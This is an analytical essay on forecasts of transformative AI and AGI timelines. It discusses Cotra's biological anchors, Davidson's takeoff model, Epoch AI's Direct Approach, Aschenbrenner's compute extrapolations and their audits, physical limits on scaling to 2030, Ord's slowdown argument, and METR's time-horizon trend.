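| Neural network, long horizon | An example lasts 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 to 10^40 | 15% |
| Genome | The network has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

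The ranges for the neural networks follow from the central values above, and Cotra's full distributions are wider. Her figure for evolution was 10^41, although Alexander's second review gives 10^45. She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. The median of the whole mixture is about 10^35 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

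### From a requirement to a date

Next Cotra estimated how much computation the most expensive training run of each year could use. She expected a developer to spend $1 billion on one run by 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double every 2.5 years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, depending on the anchor, up to a fixed limit.

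By 2050 American GDP might be about $50 trillion, so 1% of it is $5 × 10^11. With a thousandfold gain from algorithms, the calculation is roughly

5 × 10^11 dollars × 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar × 1,000 = 2 × 10^35 effective FLOP

About half of Cotra's probability lies below this amount, which is why her median falls near 2050. She calculates the probability for any other year by multiplying the chance that each anchor's requirement is affordable by then by the anchor's weight, and adding up the results. The model assumes that a transformative system is available as soon as somebody could afford to train it, and therefore that the necessary data and engineering are already in place.

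### The estimate of algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest. The 2019 network, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had therefore halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Hernandez and Brown also found that, on fixed hardware, the time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of planning problems had halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

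Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than this because researchers can aim directly at a narrow task with a clear score, but could not yet do so for a transformative system. Such a system might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to change her number, some in the opposite direction.

Later estimates suggest those readers were right. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander puts actual algorithmic progress at threefold a year, compared with a forecast of about 1.3-fold. He attributes the gap to the choice of task, which was matching AlexNet. By the late 2010s this was easy and researchers had already found most of the big savings, while much more remained to be found at the frontier. According to Alexander, later research shows that measured rates of algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy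 and hard tasks.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also explains that the simple picture of effective compute assumes a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every size. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperforms older designs in large models and can do worse than them in small ones. Matching AlexNet takes so little compute that a test at that level would miss much of the transformer's benefit.

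It probably matters less that the task was visual. Epoch AI cites a 2022 estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that computer vision algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80% interval of about 1.8- to 6-fold. Hernandez and Brown's rate is just below that interval.

The newer figure of threefold a year is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates close to it measure different things, so their agreement is weak support for it. The person who made MIRI's 60-fold catch-up estimate expects about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

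### The 2025 and 2026 reviews

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model. His report for Open Philanthropy estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute. In his model, the early systems attract investment and help with research, which speeds up the transition. Alexander's summary, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, puts its length at about three years. Adding this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

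In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data on what had happened since. Alexander's summary of the comparison says that physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold (with rounding). But he gives the same figure, 3.6-fold, for the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected. Crox puts the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold and the measured growth at about 12-fold.

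The next table shows how long each rate would take to gain twelve orders of magnitude.

| Growth in effective compute per year | What the figure describes | Years to gain 10^12 | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Forecast, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6× | Forecast, according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7× | Measured, according to Alexander | 12 | 2032 |
| 12× | Measured, according to Crox | 11 | 2031 |

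Crox's figure of 2.5 reproduces Cotra's median, while Alexander's figure of 3.6 gives a result that is off by at least eight years. Either 3.6 is a mistake or it describes only the early years of the forecast, when Cotra expected spending to jump.

Alexander's main diagnosis still holds. Cotra was nearly right about physical compute. On her assumptions, $1 billion would buy a training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and xAI's Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10^26. But she expected algorithms to improve only about fourfold in those five years, while a rate of threefold a year gives a 243-fold improvement. If we change only the rate of algorithmic progress and remove her upper limit on such progress, the model reaches 10^35 FLOP in about 2033.

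He is less accurate about where the revised date comes from, writing that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's calculation, the new growth rates alone move full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from a lower training requirement. Crox guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used Davidson's model to work out how much more compute the remaining tasks would need. This reduced the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Crox's final scenarios have full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, for an average of 2030.

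So the 2030 date depends on a new guess about the requirement as well as better growth rates. Crox started from what existing AI systems could do. Davidson's estimate of the remaining gap still draws on brains, since one of its seven considerations is how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

### Yudkowsky, Nostalgebraist and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021. He thought the brain's computation was a very poor guide to what a different design would need, and he expected new ideas that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Alexander compares this to aviation, where nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. Yudkowsky also expected AGI before the 2050s, because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would have decades to find something better.

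Alexander accepts the conclusion about dates but thinks the prediction of a new paradigm has failed so far. Scaling laws have mostly held, and he sees only two changes in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew. Around 2024, developers began to let models use much more compute while answering a question, and the length of tasks that models could complete started to grow faster. He considers the second change too small to explain the error in her forecast.

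A reply to his 2026 review disputes this, arguing that using extra compute to answer questions is the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier version had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If a model can improve without a correspondingly larger training run, training compute has become a worse guide to ability. A commenter who partly defended Cotra estimated that the change yielded roughly two years of progress almost for free, but said developers can't keep lengthening answers for long, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

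Alexander and his critic also disagree about the stranger anchors. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The critic is not reassured, and compares this to an economist's growth forecast that gives some chance to the Second Coming and some to a gift of alien technology. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

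This complaint has some mathematical basis. If someone multiplies five independent guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two, the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. But this works only when every guess is roughly right, so averaging the anchors can't help if the brain is irrelevant to what they all estimate.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist thought the model mostly restated its assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to repeat evolution. Alexander replies that the model is still useful because it estimates when this would happen. Hardware prices turned out not to be the main problem, but Nostalgebraist had also noted in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers.

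Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified a related fault in 2022. Cotra gave probability distributions for the computation required but single values for the growth rates of hardware and algorithms. Her stated uncertainty therefore left out the input that turned out to be most wrong, and the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

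A more personal criticism is that Cotra may have unconsciously adjusted her inputs until they gave a date that respectable people could accept. One critic notes that when she shortened her median to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation, and only a little to events. Alexander replies that hardly any other study of algorithmic progress was available to her in 2020. A participant in the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* agrees that the foundation's view at the time amounted to a median of about 30 years. But he recalls that only Cotra's report gave that answer, while another of the foundation's reports gave a much later date and Davidson's gave an earlier one. Nobody can rule out unconscious adjustment, but a foundation enforcing an official date would probably have published more consistent numbers.

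### What a corrected input can prove

Alexander finds the model's history encouraging, because correcting two inputs, or even one, would have made it look prescient. But AGI has not arrived, so the corrected model so far agrees only with current opinion, which isn't independent of the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists Davidson's model and a later one from Epoch AI among those that use Cotra's method. People who correct a forecast also tend to stop when the answer looks sensible to them, and what looks sensible now is different from what looked sensible six years ago.

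The forecast of physical compute has been tested and did well, but the requirement of 10^35 FLOP has barely been tested. GPT-4 passed the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP by 2023 without making the economy grow ten times faster, so that anchor failed, at least if read literally. Alexander thinks the shortest horizons have failed too, because models already complete tasks that take people seconds but are not yet AGI.

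Cotra's horizon is the time a model needs for each training example, whereas Alexander is measuring the length of the tasks it can do after training. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting one word at a time, and can then do work that takes a person hours. If anything, that favours a short horizon. The largest known training run of 2025 is equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, assuming algorithms became three times more efficient each year. That is a hundredth of the bottom of the short-horizon range. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it would enter that range in about 2027, pass Cotra's median in about 2031 and reach the evolution anchor before 2040, which would properly test the anchors. At that rate, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only a year, compared with two and a half years at the rate Cotra expected.

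### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach, developed by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, leaves the brain out of the calculation. It estimates how much training a model would need for its writing to be indistinguishable from an expert's. They focus on scientific research. A model whose papers consistently passed for real ones could probably do the work behind them, and automating that work would be transformative.

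The requirement comes from a scaling law for language models:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A and B are constants. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because human writing is never fully predictable. The difference L − E measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. As this difference shrinks, the judge has to read more before deciding.

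Real judges need more text than an ideal judge, and the median guess in a poll of Epoch AI's own staff was about 53 times as much. The staff also guessed the length over which a text would have to fool an expert, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.

Suppose the model has to fool a human reader for the length of one paper. An ideal judge would need 5,600/53, or about 106, tokens to decide. If "deciding" means reaching odds of ten to one, then L − E can be at most ln(10)/106, or 0.022. With Epoch AI's central values for A and B, the combination of N and D that achieves this with the least compute takes about 10^30 FLOP.

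Epoch AI treats such figures as soft upper bounds, because there may be ways to reason well that take less compute than imitating people. It therefore multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between each figure and 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time, by five sevenths. This lowers the example from 10^30 to about 10^28.6 FLOP.

The rest resembles Cotra's model, with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, but the growth rates are now distributions too, which answers Hobbhahn's objection. The simulations give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median is 2029, and the 80% interval runs from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI says these figures are extrapolations of trends, not its overall view of when transformative AI will arrive.

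The compute requirement depends heavily on the guess about human readers, because in the scaling law, making L − E ten times smaller takes about 10^6.5 times more compute. The staff's 15th and 85th percentiles for the extra text people need were about 10 times and 290 times. Moving from one to the other changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude, or about seven after the five-sevenths adjustment. Epoch AI calls the guess perhaps the most subjective number in the model, and had no reliable data on how quickly trained readers can tell the difference.

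## Counting orders of magnitude to 2030

Unlike Cotra, Moravec and Kurzweil, who started from the brain, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, extrapolates from existing AI models. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he counts the orders of magnitude of effective compute between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, looks at how much more GPT-4 could do, and assumes that another increase of the same size will bring a similar improvement. He finds it "strikingly plausible" that AGI, by which he means a system that can do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, will arrive by 2027.

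Aschenbrenner stands to gain financially if investors come to share his expectations. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the 165-page essay.

### The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Aschenbrenner divides progress into three parts: more compute to train each model, better algorithms that make that compute go further, and what he calls "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. This table shows the first two in orders of magnitude.

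| Source of progress | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2, perhaps 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to something like a remote employee |

He puts the long-run trends at half an order of magnitude a year for compute and the same for algorithms, or tenfold a year together. Four years at that rate give four orders of magnitude, one fewer than his best guess. Reaching the fifth requires either a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he calls only plausible, or counting five years instead of four, since GPT-4 finished its main training in 2022.

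The total leaves out unhobbling because nobody knows how to measure it on the same scale. In one of Aschenbrenner's examples, asking a model to work through a mathematics problem in steps can help as much as ten times the compute. In another, GPT-4's score on a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rose from 5% to nearly 40% through further training, tools and software that let it act. He expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. In the board game Hex, giving a program about 16 times the compute per move improves its play as much as ten times the training compute. If the same relationship held for language models, 10,000 times more thinking would help about as much as 1,000 times more training. This is probably the essay's best prediction, since developers released the first models that reason at length within months of its publication.

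To translate growth in compute into ability, Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with a primary-school child and GPT-4 with a clever high-school student. On this scale, another step of the same size should produce an expert. He admits that the comparison is flawed. He ranks GPT-2 and GPT-3 by what impressed people about them, and GPT-4 largely by examinations, so the steps aren't measured on a single ability. The comparison fails for visual puzzles, since Gemini 3 Pro, released more than two years after GPT-4, still did worse than six-year-olds on BabyVision.

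Aschenbrenner also has an argument for this decade in particular that doesn't depend on the ladder. He says uncertainty about AGI should be spread over orders of magnitude of compute rather than over years. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4. At one order a year, developers would cover seven of them by 2030, which gives a 70% chance of reaching AGI by then. If growth then slows to a quarter of an order a year, the other three take twelve years. Aschenbrenner expects such a slowdown because spending can't keep growing faster than the economy and chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. On his argument, AGI therefore arrives fairly soon or possibly much later. The 70% depends on the assumed range, though, and would be 35% with a range of twenty orders.

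### Three audits

In a one-year retrospective also titled *Situational Awareness*, Delisle (2025) checked the essay's numbers against public data and found that they mostly held up. xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above a line that starts at GPT-4's training compute and rises half an order of magnitude a year, while recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were a third to a half of an order below it. Several of these figures are guesses, because the companies rarely publish their training compute.

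The audit's check on algorithms spreads the gains since GPT-4 over too short a period. Delisle multiplied gains of 1.5 from better training procedures, 2 from networks that use only part of themselves at a time and 1.2 from better data, which makes about 3.5-fold. The most optimistic published figures gave tenfold. He spread these gains over 15 months and got 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, close to Aschenbrenner's rate. But GPT-4 came out 27 months before the audit, and over that period the same gains make only 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year. A reader also objected that new training procedures often seem to offer large savings but rarely get used in big runs. However, the laboratories keep their best methods secret, so a list of public ones will miss some progress.

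Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, had Anthropic's Claude grade the essay's claims as of March 2026, and had Google's Gemini criticise the drafts twice. In Claude's grading, revenue was the clearest miss. Harris discloses the use of both models and the essay's influence on Harris's own thinking. Anthropic and Google are among the companies whose progress the essay predicts.

In mid-2026 another forum user published a scorecard of eight predictions. He graded three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade, but they were only three to six months behind the best. He disclosed that he had built the website that displays the grades and that Claude had done much of the research and drafting. He relied on the 2025 audit for the growth of compute and algorithms, so his favourable grade there adds little new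 evidence.

He also judged revenue to be well behind. Aschenbrenner had noted that OpenAI's annualized revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in six months. He expected about $10 billion by early 2025 and thought a big technology company could reach $100 billion in AI revenue by mid-2026, though three more doublings from $10 billion would make $80 billion. The scorecard's spring figures were about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic.

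By the end of the summer those figures were out of date. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives Anthropic's rate at the end of July, and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) gives OpenAI's in August. Together the two companies had passed $100 billion, but neither had done so alone, so Aschenbrenner's prediction failed as he made it. He was right about the trend, although Anthropic followed it rather than OpenAI. Doubling OpenAI's $2 billion rate of February 2024 every six months gives $64 billion in August 2026, almost exactly Anthropic's figure.

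### Google DeepMind's tenfold growth

The tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate has slightly different parts. A dollar buys 1.5 times more computing each year, investment in computing grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

The paper rounds this down to ten. The figures come from a revision of the June 2026 paper that cites results from October. The paper warns that every factor is uncertain, that the errors multiply, and that the true rate could be significantly higher or lower. It also cites a sixfold rate for algorithms. Using that rate instead of threefold would alone raise the total over a decade by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand.

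This tenfold growth applies to all the computing available for AI. Hardware and investment together grow 3.75-fold a year, close to the fourfold growth that Genewein and colleagues give for the largest training runs, but the two rates could diverge. A company can use its new chips to serve customers or run experiments without training a larger model. Aschenbrenner expected such a divergence, with the largest cluster growing threefold a year and total investment twofold.

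Aschenbrenner's agreement with Google DeepMind adds less support than it seems to, because the two forecasts share sources. Genewein's team at Google DeepMind takes the idea of effective compute partly from Aschenbrenner's essay, and both use Epoch AI's data and Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that image-recognition algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year. Aschenbrenner rounds that rate up to half an order of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, and Google DeepMind rounds it up to 3. Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because it set the rate of algorithmic progress too low.

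### From compute to ability

Knowing how much effective compute developers will have in 2030 doesn't tell anyone what the models will be able to do with it. The most precise link between the two is a scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted one of this form to language models:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which lowers it by about 11%. The hundred-thousandfold increase that Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027 would lower it by 44%. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, which would take six years if compute grew tenfold a year.

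Later laws include a floor, like the E in Epoch AI's Direct Approach. In that formula, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the error above the floor by about 30%, if developers divide the compute well between a bigger model and more text. The total error falls by a much smaller percentage because the part above the floor is small. The usual fit puts the floor at 1.69, so a model with a total error of 2.0 would fall to 1.91. That is a drop of less than 5%, compared with 11% under the earlier law.

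None of these percentages says how much better a model reasons. The error is an average over every word in the training text, and most words are easy to guess or don't matter to an argument. Small changes in accuracy can also add up over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof wrong 5% of the time and never notices its mistakes:

| Error per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 200 steps |
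|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 1 in 28,000 |
| 4.5% (11% lower) | 40% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 2.8% (44% lower) | 57% | 1 in 300 |

The same 44% reduction is a modest gain on the short proof and nearly a hundredfold gain on the long one. But nobody has shown that mistakes in reasoning fall as fast as mistakes in predicting words. The scaling law also doesn't account for a model learning to check its work, and a model that did so would do far better than the table suggests.

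Scaling trends can be badly misleading about reasoning. In 2021, "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" introduced a set of problems from high-school competitions and reported that GPT-3 solved about 5% of them. From how scores rose with model size, it concluded that relying on larger models alone would be impractical and that the field would probably need new algorithms. Aschenbrenner reports that the best model solved 50% a year later and that models solved over 90% by 2024, which he presents as a defeat for sceptics who bet against deep learning. The paper was too pessimistic about the date, but it was partly right that progress would take more than larger models. The model that reached 50% also had extra training on scientific text, wrote out its steps and chose each answer by a vote among 64 attempts.

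Some measures of ability follow smooth curves. OpenAI found one for GPT-4's success on programming problems that held over a millionfold range of compute. But a forecaster has to find the curve for each ability separately, since the curve for programming doesn't give the curve for reading a maze. Genewein and colleagues leave open how ability grows with compute in general. Exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress if each equal gain in ability takes ten times more compute than the last, but it produces exponential progress if ability grows in proportion to compute. They also report a fairly broad consensus that today's approach won't reach human-level AGI without additions such as learning continuously and remembering more. Forecasters can't predict when those additions will come by extrapolating compute.

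### The trend that OpenAI announced in 2018

Even the growth of compute can surprise people who extrapolate it. AI Impacts quotes a 2018 OpenAI analysis which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, but AI Impacts did not check the calculations. The text gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and the graph's caption gives 3.43 months.

At a doubling every 3.4 months, eight more years would have multiplied compute by about 300 million. Growth of four to five times a year, closer to what followed, gives 65,000 to 390,000. The extrapolation would therefore have been too high by a factor of roughly 800 to 5,000, from a small-looking difference in the annual rate:

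| Growth | Per year | Over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | about 300 million-fold |
| Fivefold a year | 5-fold | 390,000-fold |
| Fourfold a year | 4-fold | 65,000-fold |

OpenAI's starting point explains much of this. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards in 2012, and researchers could rent existing machines to multiply that by thousands. The last point on the graph was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that used an exceptional amount of compute for its time. Once the largest runs filled a data centre, developers had to build a new one to go further. OpenAI's growth rate of 11.5-fold a year is close to the tenfold a year now quoted for effective compute, but it covers physical operations alone.

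### What could stop the growth by 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030, FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 | 10,000 times |
| Chips | 9 × 10^29 | 50,000 times |
| Data | 2 × 10^30 | 80,000 times |
| Delay | 3 × 10^31 | 1,000,000 times |

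These are central estimates, and the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible if someone was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Starting from Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, training runs would reach that size in late 2029 if compute grew fourfold a year, or in early 2029 if it grew fivefold. So the present pace could last about three more years before it met the first limit.

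**Money** comes first because it pays for everything else. Aschenbrenner expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), those four companies planned that much capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Not all of it is for AI, but his 2026 figure was, if anything, too low. His later figures are more doubtful. He equates $1 trillion with 3% of American GDP, so $8 trillion would be about a quarter of it. China has invested more than 40% of its GDP for two decades, but that investment was spread across the whole economy, including railways and flats.

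If investment stopped growing but stayed high, the other two factors in Google DeepMind's estimate would still give 1.5 × 3, or 4.5-fold, growth a year. A thousandfold gain in effective compute would then take about four and a half years instead of three. This projection is probably too optimistic, since researchers need more and more compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

**Power** was the tightest limit Epoch AI found. It expected the largest single site in 2030 to draw 1 to 5 gigawatts, and thought developers could use more by linking several sites. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts xAI's Colossus 2 first in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That is already close to the low end of the range for 2030, and to Aschenbrenner's forecast of one gigawatt for 2026, although the largest clusters Delisle found in 2025 were drawing about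 half of what that forecast implied.

To stay on Aschenbrenner's trend line, the largest cluster would have to reach 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 in 2030, the latter being more than a fifth of American electricity production. He argues that natural gas could supply the 100 gigawatts with 1,200 new wells. By his own figures for output per well, those wells would supply only 50 to 80 gigawatts, depending on the type of power station. The plan is still feasible despite this error, because the country could drill twice as many wells. He was right to worry more about turbines. GE Vernova, one of the few companies that make large ones, expected to end 2025 with orders stretching into 2029, so anyone who hasn't ordered turbines for a gas-powered site in 2028 will have trouble getting them.

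**Chips** for AI depend on memory and packaging as well as the factories that make processors. Aschenbrenner pointed out in 2024 that AI used less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most such chips, so AI could expand by taking capacity from phone chips. He expected earlier bottlenecks in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, and in the packaging that joins the two.

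The high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use has become scarce. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three companies that make it, had committed their whole supply for 2026 before the year began. Manufacturers can make more by switching production from ordinary memory, but that makes computers and phones more expensive, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Without enough memory, a developer who buys ten times as many processors doesn't get ten times the compute.

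**Data** worried Aschenbrenner more than any other limit, and he saw "a very real chance" that a shortage would stall progress. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and one cleaned-up collection of the public web has about 30 trillion. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs a model of about 40 trillion parameters and some 800 trillion tokens, equal to about 27 passes through that collection. Aschenbrenner cites research in which repeating the same text stopped helping after about 16 passes.

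Developers have partly got round this by changing how models learn. Genewein and colleagues still expect high-quality text to run out later this decade, but they write that the later stages of training, in which models often practise on made-up tasks, have begun to use as much compute as training on text, or more. A model can attempt the same problem thousands of times and learn from the successes. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and it's less clear how to do it for a legal argument or a diagnosis. Pictures and video are another source of training data, and Epoch AI had included them in its estimate.

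**Delay** is the least familiar limit. A training run consists of many small adjustments to the model, and each has to finish before the next begins. Developers can process more examples at once, but beyond a certain number the model learns little from the extra ones. A run that has to end within a few months can therefore make only a limited number of useful adjustments. Epoch AI put this limit more than a hundred times above the limit for power, so it hardly matters for training on text before 2030. Training on long tasks could lower it. If an agent needs a day to finish a task and find out whether it succeeded, a training run of 100 days has room for only about 100 rounds of learning, however many chips the developer owns.

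### Ord's case for a slowdown

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks the easiest gains have already been made. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. His argument is about reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get a reward for success. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimates that developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started with so little. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million.

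The arithmetic is sound. If practice takes 0.1% of a training budget, 100 times more practice raises the total by about 10%. If it takes half the budget, the same increase multiplies the total by about 50. Google DeepMind's account of where training compute now goes suggests that developers are close to the second case. Ord also estimates, from charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking per question takes 10,000 times more practice. Longer thinking takes less compute to develop, but it uses more compute on every question.

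The best reply is that those charts describe one method at one time, and methods improve. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed score fell five- to thirteenfold a year, though some of that drop came from competition between sellers. Qwen's small models made their large gains on children's puzzles in 2026 without getting bigger. Ord could answer that falling prices make it cheaper to match last year's performance, whereas his argument is about the cost of exceeding it. Aschenbrenner, who expects much faster progress, agrees with Ord that developers can collect these gains only once, but they disagree about whether AGI will arrive before the gains run out.

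## METR's time horizon and the extrapolation of measured ability

A forecaster can skip the uncertain step of inferring ability from compute by testing each new model, plotting the results against release dates and extending the curve. This requires a scale with no upper limit, but most tests have a maximum score. According to Sarma and colleagues, models often reach the ceiling of leading tests within two years of the tests' release.

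METR measures AI ability in human working time, a scale with no maximum score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### From timed tasks to a trend

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, lasting from one second to more than 20 hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a long one that involves writing code to match payments from different time zones and in different currencies. Experts took almost 24 hours on average. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

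METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable times, METR mostly uses an expert's estimate.

Next, each model attempts each task six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

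p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is a little over one hour, so β is about 0.6. On this curve the model would succeed 82% of the time on one-hour tasks and 30% of the time on 48-hour tasks.

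Finally, METR plots the leading models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

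### A year on from GPT-5

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. If the doubling time is D days, the trend predicts

horizon = 214 minutes × 2^(days since August 2025 / D)

METR's doubling time depends on which models it includes:

| Models included | Doubling time | February 2026 | August 2026 | Reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
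| Since 2019 | 196 days | 7 hours | 13 hours | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 9 hours | 25 hours | August 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 15 hours | 62 hours | December 2026 |

Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours in February fell between the two faster trends. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026) gives its horizon as at least 16 hours. That already exceeded the slowest trend's prediction for August.

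In March, METR (2026) reported that its fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20%. GPT-5's 214 minutes predates the correction and Opus 4.6's 12 hours comes after it, so comparing them understates progress. The published values imply a doubling every 104 days. If GPT-5's value fell by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 88 days, and the three forecasts for August 2026 would drop to about 10, 20 and 50 hours.

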